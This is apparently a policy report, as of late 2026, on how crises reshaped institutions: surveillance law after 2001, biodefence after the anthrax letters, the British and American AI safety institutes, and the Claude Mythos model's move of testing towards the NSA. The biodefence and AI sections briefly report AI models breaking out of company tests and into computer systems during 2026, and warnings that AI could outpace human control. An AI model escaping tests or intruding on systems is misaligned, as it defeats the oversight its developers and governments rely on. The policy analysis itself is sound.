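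The Congressional Research Service reports that on 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to replace the powers that would lapse. A president acting on such an order would be relying on his own authority, as Bush did in October 2001, but would be doing so publicly rather than in secret.

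In November the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees supported a renewal before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, took over. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected to doing this without a proper debate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was still open on 18 November.

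The privacy board was in no position to advise Congress. In January 2025 Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members without giving a reason, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the three sued. They had been working on a section 702 report to inform Congress before the 2026 deadline. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal, but the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). That October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about a different agency. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still arguing for the board's independence.

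The board did publish a staff report on section 702 in April 2026, under rules that its full membership had adopted in 2024 for periods without a quorum. The report found that the programme was valuable and that compliance had improved. It also warned that the FBI might now be missing threats because it searched the data for information about Americans too rarely. That concern is reasonable, since an agency can become too cautious after a scandal. But civil liberties lawyers quoted by Nextgov refused to treat the report as the board's work, because the law had intended several independent members to test one another's conclusions. The board had been useful in 2014 because members from both parties examined secret files and a majority said publicly that a programme did not work. By 2026 the president had left the board unable to do that, although the statute had not changed.

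### How well the ratchet fits

Higgs's ratchet effect, in which government powers shrink after a crisis but not to their earlier size, describes the spending figures well. The legal powers are more mixed:

| Power gained after the attacks | Did it have an expiry date? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider national security letters | No | Permanent, with later safeguards |
| "Significant purpose" test | Yes | Permanent since 2006 |
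| Bulk telephone records | Only through section 215 | Ended in 2015; successor closed in 2019 |
| Section 215 orders for any records | Yes | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Roving wiretaps in intelligence cases | Yes | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Yes | Lapsed in June 2026; collection authorised until March 2027 |

Expiry dates helped to end some of these powers, but the ones that ended for good were also ones the agencies could manage without. The telephone programme had produced almost nothing, and the FBI had substitutes for section 215. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on section 702. The government has an interest in a high figure, but the effort to restore the law suggests that the agencies do depend on it. Posner and Vermeule's doubt about the ratchet is therefore partly right. No general force preserved the emergency powers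 of 2001. Those that lasted had either a permanent statute or agencies willing to fight for them.

Use of section 702 has grown despite the reforms. The government reported about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013 and almost 350,000 in 2025. Some of that growth would have happened without the 2001 attacks, because far more of the world's communication now passes through American companies, and the agencies use the law against hackers as well as terrorists. But the FBI's searches for Americans in the collected data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the bureau admitted to improper searches for people connected with the Capitol riot of 2021 and the racial justice protests of 2020, and tightened its procedures.

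Most of the real reductions in surveillance followed evidence that an agency had misused a power or gained little from it. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes an AI attack would lead to restraint. After 2001 the agencies received new powers within weeks, while the first body meant to oversee them took three years to create and another nine to get a full-time chairman. An AI scandal about the agencies, such as the discovery that one had used a model to spy on American citizens, would more closely resemble the revelations of 1975. But the law that followed the Church Committee limited whom the agencies could spy on and left them free to improve their technology. A similar law for AI might protect citizens' privacy without making the models safer.

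## How the anthrax letters of 2001 expanded biodefence research and laboratory rules

A week after the September 11 attacks, someone began posting anthrax spores to American news organisations. Two more letters, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that is often fatal when people inhale the spores. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. The date of the September attacks and the words "Death to America" were written in the letters, which suggested that al-Qaeda or its sympathisers had sent them.

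Congress soon provided billions of dollars for biodefence, meaning research, medicines and planning against biological attack. In 2008, the FBI concluded that the spores in the letters had come from the US Army's biodefence institute.

### The flask at Fort Detrick

According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in the early years whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had kept the strain ever since, and laboratories around the world had samples. In August 2002 the FBI's investigation of Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, became widely known. The FBI later cleared him.

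By 2007 investigators had used genetic tests to trace the anthrax to a single flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The Department of Justice argued that Ivins had feared losing his vaccine programme, which was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks. If that was his motive, the government's response gave him what he wanted.

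The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. If the flask was the source, someone would have had to grow more spores from its contents, which could have taken from a few days to several months. The panel took no view on Ivins's guilt. The FBI replied that it had relied on ordinary detective work as well as science. The spores therefore probably came from the Army institute, but this has not been proven.

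### Where the money went

President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation on 10 January 2002, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. The table shows how spending grew, with figures from *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2007). The civilian column is the total minus the Defense Department's share and Project BioShield, a fund for buying medicines.

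| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence | Project BioShield | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.6bn | – | $0.7bn |
| 2002 | $3.9bn | – | $1.0bn |
| 2003 | $4.6bn | – | $1.1bn |
| 2004 | $5.1bn | $0.9bn | $1.2bn |
| 2005 | $5.7bn | $2.5bn | $1.3bn |

Civilian biodefence spending rose almost tenfold in four years, while the military's rose by about 80 per cent. Most of the new money went to the Department of Health and Human Services. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian spending outside BioShield at $5.5 billion to $6 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013. The partial retreat that Higgs's ratchet predicts hardly happened, at least before adjusting for inflation.

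Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 because drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years so companies could count on a buyer. The Department of Homeland Security had to find that a microbe or poison posed a serious enough threat to the population, and the Department of Health and Human Services could then buy medicines against it for the national stockpile.

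Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Its funds for bioterrorism research rose from $270 million in 2002 to at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. NIAID had identified a shortage of secure laboratories as the main gap the letters exposed, and it then paid for many of the new ones. It aimed to protect the public by commissioning more work on dangerous microbes, so it was neither a safety institution nor a capability agency in the sense used here.

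High-containment laboratories operate at the top two of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola. The United States had five sites with level 4 laboratories before the attacks, three of them built in the 1990s, so some growth was already under way. By June 2009 it had seven level 4 laboratories in operation and expected to have 13, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The number of registered level 3 laboratories more than tripled between 2004 and 2008.

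### Stricter rules and few inspectors

Rules on dangerous pathogens also existed before the letters. The 1996 anti-terrorism law required laboratories to register before sending or receiving any of the listed microbes and toxins known as select agents. Laboratories that only kept them did not have to register.

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 closed that gap. Anyone who possesses or uses a select agent must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or, for threats to crops and livestock, the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks each worker against criminal, immigration and security databases. Laboratories must have written safety and security plans and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and regulators can suspend or revoke a registration. Institutions face fines of up to $500,000 for each violation.

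These powers go well beyond the advisory role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the CDC has used them. By April 2009 it had referred 48 institutions for possible violations, and the Health Department's inspector general had fined 13 of them a total of about $2 million. But the CDC also runs its own high-containment laboratories, so it partly regulates itself.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government created in 2004, could only advise. It had no inspectors and could not stop an experiment.

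In fiscal 2005 the two regulators had about $16 million between them for this work, or 0.3 per cent of civilian biodefence spending outside BioShield. Inspecting a laboratory costs far less than building and running one, so a small share is not alarming in itself. The trend at the CDC, which oversaw most of the new laboratories, is more worrying:

| Year | Registered level 3 laboratories | CDC programme's budget | Inspectors | Laboratories per inspector |
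|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 415 | $14.2m | 25 | 17 |
| 2005 | 782 | $13.5m | 29 | 27 |
| 2006 | 1,086 | $13.0m | 31 | 35 |
| 2007 | 1,176 | $14.3m | 27 | 44 |
| 2008 | 1,362 | $12.1m | 28 | 49 |

The last column somewhat overstates the strain, because one visit can cover several laboratories at the same university. The number of registered institutions grew more slowly, from 150 to 242, which raised the number per inspector from six to about nine. Still, the regulator had more to inspect each year and, by 2008, less money, even before adjusting for inflation.

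### What the auditors found

None of the 12 federal agencies the GAO asked was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories, and none knew how many there were. The law required laboratories to register if they possessed select agents, so a laboratory that worked only on other dangerous microbes, such as West Nile virus, did not have to. Each agency had paid for the laboratories it thought it needed, and nobody had worked out how many the country needed. In Britain, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory needed the regulator's consent or a licence before starting work on genetically modified human pathogens or on animal pathogens.

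Oversight also depended heavily on laboratories reporting their own accidents. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease that usually affects livestock, while cleaning a chamber used for an experiment. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later but did not notice the infection because the worker had no symptoms yet. Doctors identified the disease in April, but the university did not tell the CDC, although the law required it to. The infection became known a year later, when a watchdog group found it in documents obtained under the state's freedom of information law.

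The GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor put one body in charge of assessing the whole expansion. In 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC's laboratories, the GAO reported that there was still no such body, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

### Why more laboratories can mean more danger

A new laboratory can help develop a vaccine or give a state somewhere to test a suspicious powder, but it is also another place where a microbe can escape or an employee can steal one. Experts told GAO auditors that human error creates some baseline risk at every high-containment laboratory, and the GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) warned that the risk is greater at new laboratories with less experience.

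Small risks add up across many laboratories. If, purely for illustration, each laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious release in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release among *n* laboratories would be 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 4 per cent a year for the 415 laboratories of 2004 and about 13 per cent for the 1,362 of 2008. The true risk per laboratory is unknown and might fall as staff gain experience, and no agency was responsible for estimating it.

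The number of people with CDC approval to work around select agents rose from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008. If Ivins was guilty, he was the only one of several thousand scientists and technicians over some 60 years to carry out such an attack. This suggests that the risk from any one person is very small, but one case is too few to estimate it with confidence.

Such a person is also very hard to detect in advance. Ivins kept his security clearance during the investigation and passed a lie detector test about the attacks. In 2003 he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian staff. When the Army barred him from its high-containment laboratories in November 2007, he was still certified under its programme for checking that staff were reliable.

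Counting the stock does not help much in detecting theft either. Someone could take a little liquid from a flask of spores and replace it with water, and normal counting errors could hide a loss of up to 5 per cent. Even a trace would be enough to grow more. AI models present a similar problem, since a thief can copy one and leave the original in place.

After the FBI named Ivins, the White House asked the advisory board whether the country needed stricter checks on laboratory staff. The board wanted some improvements but advised against a formal national programme, because there was little evidence that such checks could identify a dangerous insider. Some scientists also feared that intrusive checks would damage morale. This advice was reasonable given the evidence. But if neither screening nor stocktaking can reliably stop an insider, the number of laboratories and people with access matters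 more, and nobody was managing that number.

### What the research produced

Defenders of the expansion can point to the products it yielded. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of governments' growing reliance on medicines for security, reports that BioShield had added 11 products to the national stockpile and that about 80 more were in development. The wider effort produced raxibacumab, a treatment for inhaled anthrax. Regulators approved it under a rule that accepts evidence from animals, because researchers cannot ethically infect people with anthrax to test a drug.

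The defenders also argue more broadly that the same research helps against natural disease. Sell and Watson classified 88 per cent of the proposed civilian biodefence budget for 2014 as funding programmes that also had other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for epidemics. Only 12 of the 38 states that answered a 1998 survey had a public health laboratory at level 3, but by 2009 every state had one. The Health Department's office for developing emergency medicines spent $959 million on new antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*.

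Critics replied that money spent directly on common diseases would have done more good. By early 2005 more than 750 researchers had signed an open letter complaining that biodefence was displacing other work. They counted 497 NIAID grants since 2001 that mentioned the microbes most feared as weapons, compared with 33 in the previous five years, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27 per cent.

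The products do not show whether the expansion made the country safer overall. No large anthrax attack has tested the stockpile, and the stockpile may have played no part in preventing one. The country might also have been able to develop the same medicines with fewer laboratories.

### A response that came before the culprit

By the time investigators traced the spores to the flask, the government had spent or allocated over $40 billion on biological threats. The last part of BioShield's original fund, nearly $2.2 billion that Congress had committed in 2004, became available in October 2008, two months after the FBI publicly accused Ivins.

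The accusation did prompt some action. The CDC inspected the Army institute for two weeks, and the Defense Department halted work there to check its stocks. An Army task force and a government-wide working group reviewed security. But civilian biodefence spending did not fall, and the CDC programme's estimated budget for 2009 was $13.6 million, still less than in 2004.

The delay in finding a culprit only partly explains this. The public knew by August 2002 that the FBI was looking at a former Army researcher, and Congress still created BioShield two years later. The medicines would also have been worth having whoever sent the letters, since they work equally well against foreign and domestic anthrax. If officials had suspected the institute from the start, they would probably still have bought the medicines because the September attacks were so recent, but they might have built fewer laboratories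 and hired more inspectors.

By 2008 universities, companies and state health departments had buildings or staff that depended on biodefence money, while no comparable group backed the corrected account of the attacks. An AI attack that officials first blamed on a foreign state could also leave institutions dependent on emergency money, even if investigators later traced it to an American system, such as one of the models that broke out of company tests in 2026. Congress could reduce that risk by holding back part of the money until investigators had established the cause.

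## How the alarm of 2023 created AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it within two months. ChatGPT alarmed enough people that by the end of 2023 Britain and the United States had each set up a public institute to test advanced AI, even though it had caused no disaster and no hostile government had built it. Neither institute has had the power to stop a model's release.

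### Warnings from the people who built it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No company paused, but the May warning was hard for ministers to dismiss because it came from industry leaders.

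Michelle Donelan, who ran Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The comparison is loose, because Americans in 1957 feared what the Soviet Union would do next, while Donelan described surprise at "a technology of our own creation". Since there was no rival to catch up with, testing the technology was a natural remedy.

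The British government started with broader aims than testing, however. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million. The taskforce was meant to research safety, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to Donelan, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

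Safety became the team's main job during the summer. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Eleven weeks later the team, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, had more than 50 years of combined experience in the field, according to its progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In November the team became the AI Safety Institute, and its other two jobs went back to DSIT.

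Intelligence officials were involved almost from the start. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. In the same report, Hogarth praised his director's "'General Groves' energy", a reference to the officer who ran the American atomic bomb project.

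Kingdon's theory that crises help proposals that are already prepared fits this case only partly. The form of the organisation was familiar from the pandemic, but the plan for a testing institute was not ready when the government announced the £100 million. The Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* proposed a similar national laboratory, called Sentinel, two months later, in June 2023. The half-formed plan could still succeed because no established agency seems to have wanted the job.

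### What the institutes were allowed to do

Sunak launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Donelan told the delegates that the declaration committed them to deepening their understanding of the risks (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). It did not require anyone to act on a particular model. Governments had agreed two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but that accident had caused actual damage, and an international agency already had draft rules.

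The founding paper of Britain's AI Safety Institute says that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Companies had promised it access to their models but could withdraw that access. The industry association techUK (2024) reported that the institute called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight". By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. It wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year.

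In the United States, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government about the training, security and safety tests of their largest models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Britain never required as much, but the order only made companies report and gave officials no power to refuse a model a licence.

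The Commerce Department, rather than the order itself, created the American AI Safety Institute. It did so at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The institute tested models by agreement with the companies, as the British institute did, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024.

Money for the American institute came late. In March 2024 the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer announces first of its kind funding* announced "up to $10 million" for it. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had asked for the funding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. But Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent the same year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust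 Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), so NIST had less to spare for its new institute. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, which is probably low for AI specialists, $10 million would employ 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computers.

American defence agencies did not obviously gain from the alarm of 2023. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024, about 180 times the American safety institute's budget. It had largely prepared that request before ChatGPT's effects were clear, but it requested about the same amount a year later.

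In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that both directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and made the US AI Safety Institute the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. It also directed the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The NSA was therefore already responsible for some of the testing before Donald Trump returned to office.

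### The repeal and the new names

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the companies' only legal duty to share their safety test results. The administration considered that duty too burdensome and bad for innovation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The institute survived because it did not depend on the order, but Congress had never passed a law to make it permanent.

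Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, changed its name to the AI Security Institute. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He argued that its staff were scientists who studied the most serious risks and did not rule on free speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination".

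Much of the work stayed the same. The founding paper had listed four priorities:

- dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons
- effects on society, including bias and harm to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of human control

Kyle kept the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. He narrowed its work on AI's effects on society, although it continued to publish research into how chatbots change people's political opinions. He also announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

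Critics thought the government had dropped a real problem to please Washington, where Trump's officials associated "AI safety" with censorship. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. The government could reply that an institute of this size has to choose what to work on, and that other British regulators already deal with discrimination. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later found this arrangement inadequate. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes patchy laws and many regulators with nobody coordinating them, and warns that the risks are greatest for Black and other minority ethnic people.

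The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer be held back. The centre would test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and examine foreign AI systems. It would also take on a new task, odd for a safety institution, of defending American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

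The technical work continued under the new name. CAISI kept its agreements with the companies, and OpenAI credited its staff in 2025 with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. That autumn CAISI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compared their performance with that of American models and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Showing that a rival's models are worse than American ones is closer to trade promotion than to ordinary safety work, such as testing those models for security flaws.

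Both governments had moved towards security, but Britain had mainly changed its emphasis. The US government had also ended a legal duty and given CAISI a second purpose that could conflict with its first. CAISI lost much of its testing role to the NSA in 2026.

### Britain's response to the shocks of 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, as AI companies began to disclose that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. He let his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet. Narayan rejected "tech boosterism" and promised regulation for the "material risks" to jobs and national security, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026).

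In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (14 September 2026), Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body with power to punish wrongdoing. Under its proposals, high-risk systems would need approval in advance. The committee noted that British regulators could not test an AI system before its release or prevent that release, and that the AI Security Institute had "no statutory power".

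In a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier factory laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, had more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not say when.

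The money came sooner. The institute's core budget had been £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year, and the plan published by DSIT (2025) gave it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations". With 2 per cent inflation, that would have been a real cut of about 16 per cent by the last year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released on 24 October, added £120 million. The institute was one of several beneficiaries:

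| Recipient | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing models and developing technical standards |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investing in British AI companies |

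If the government spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year. Most of the rest of the package pays for more AI to defend against hackers and disease. These programmes neither restrain AI developers nor produce weapons.

Three and a half weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps included the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a model's release. The committee praised the institute highly but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

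The institute itself then raised the alarm on 29 November, writing to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

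Burnham released the letter the next day and quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior committee of MPs that questions the Prime Minister. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

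The second and third principles would fill some of the gaps the business committee had found, if governments made them binding. At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to cooperate with the institute. The bill he promised to pass, on cyber security, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours but would not give anyone the power to stop a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 there was still no such law.

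A recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry had added to the pressure. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed suggested that the hackers had used AI tools. He added that November had brought more reports of AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published by the business committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The October money cannot have been a response to the November attacks. The summer's break-ins may have contributed to it, but the new government had already said it took the risks seriously.

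### British defence spending on AI

The Ministry of Defence does not appear to publish a total for its AI spending, much of which is part of larger programmes. In May 2025 it announced more than £1 billion for one programme, a Digital Targeting Web that will use AI to connect sensors with weapons. That is nearly three times the funding the institute can expect over the four years to 2029/30, including the extra £120 million.

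The next month's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million out of a £2 billion civilian AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Rangarajan notes in *Spending Review digital technologies and AI* that defence was one of the two departments with the largest overall increases. But defence spending was rising because of Russia's war in Ukraine, and would probably have risen even without ChatGPT. The alarm of 2023 built up the institute without visibly taking anything from the armed forces or giving them much.

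### Why the British institute kept more

By autumn 2026 the American centre still had a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The obvious explanation is Trump, who had campaigned against Biden's order. That order was identified with the Democrats, whereas in Britain a Conservative government founded the institute, a Labour government kept it, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak with creating a "global asset".

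Party politics explains the repeal and the American centre's new purpose well, but not the funding gap, which already existed under Biden, when senators of both parties supported the American institute. The budget process probably mattered more. A British government with a majority can usually fund a new body as it likes, and in the institute's founding paper the government promised it money for the rest of the decade. The American institute had to ask Congress for money every year, through a parent agency whose budget was shrinking.

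Britain also had less to lose from strict testing, which puts few British firms at risk because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Testing gives Britain influence over a technology it mostly does not make. In Washington, the same policy can look like a handicap in a race with China. The British institute's links with GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre may have helped too, because they gave it allies who needed its results, though the American centre also had security partners and they did not save its budget.

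The British institute still has no legal independence. It is part of a government department, and a future minister could cut its budget or keep its letters private, much as Trump disabled the American privacy board without changing the statute. It also depends on foreign companies for access to their models. If the US government told those companies to stop sharing models before release, Britain would have no legal power to require access.

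## How Claude Mythos moved model testing towards the NSA, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In an order eight weeks later, President Donald Trump gave the NSA director the job of deciding which American models were good enough at hacking to need special handling. The Commerce Department's CAISI already had agreements to test such models, but the order did not mention CAISI.

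People were alarmed by what criminals or foreign governments could do with a model like Mythos. Mythos itself had harmed nobody, and it came from an American company, not a rival state.

### A model that Anthropic held back

Mythos is a general-purpose model whose programming skill also makes it good at finding mistakes in other people's code. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws, many of them critical, that the software's developers did not know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). If defenders find such a flaw first, they can fix it before attackers exploit it. Otherwise, attackers can exploit it until someone repairs it.

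Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. More than 40 organisations received access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Flaws Across Major Systems* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the first. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, by early June Anthropic was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, including water and healthcare organisations.

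Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the most alarming report about Mythos. At a hearing on 11 June, he said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The NSA declined to comment. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a more cautious account from an unnamed official, who said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. According to the official, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean that it could have exploited them in that time.

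Others also doubted Warner's wording. Shashank Joshi, whose *Economist* article had spread the quotation, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. Neither Warner nor the signatories were neutral, since he wanted compulsory testing and they wanted officials to lift a restriction on the models. Mythos probably sped up the search for weaknesses a great deal, but how far it got into any classified system is unknown.

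Warner made his claim nine days after Trump signed the executive order on AI testing, so the claim cannot have caused the order. Officials may already have known about the tests.

### Treasury, CAISI and the draft Trump rejected

The Treasury moved first, although it had played little part in AI policy before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also questioned the chief executives of AI and technology companies about security. Bessent had a reasonable claim to be involved because the Treasury is responsible for protecting the financial system, and banks run on the software in which Mythos was finding flaws.

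CAISI had a stronger formal claim to model testing, but it could not keep a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Slashdot (2026). Officials disliked his connection with Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork.

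The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Under him, CAISI signed agreements on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. So a month before the executive order, five leading American developers had voluntarily given a civilian agency access to their models.

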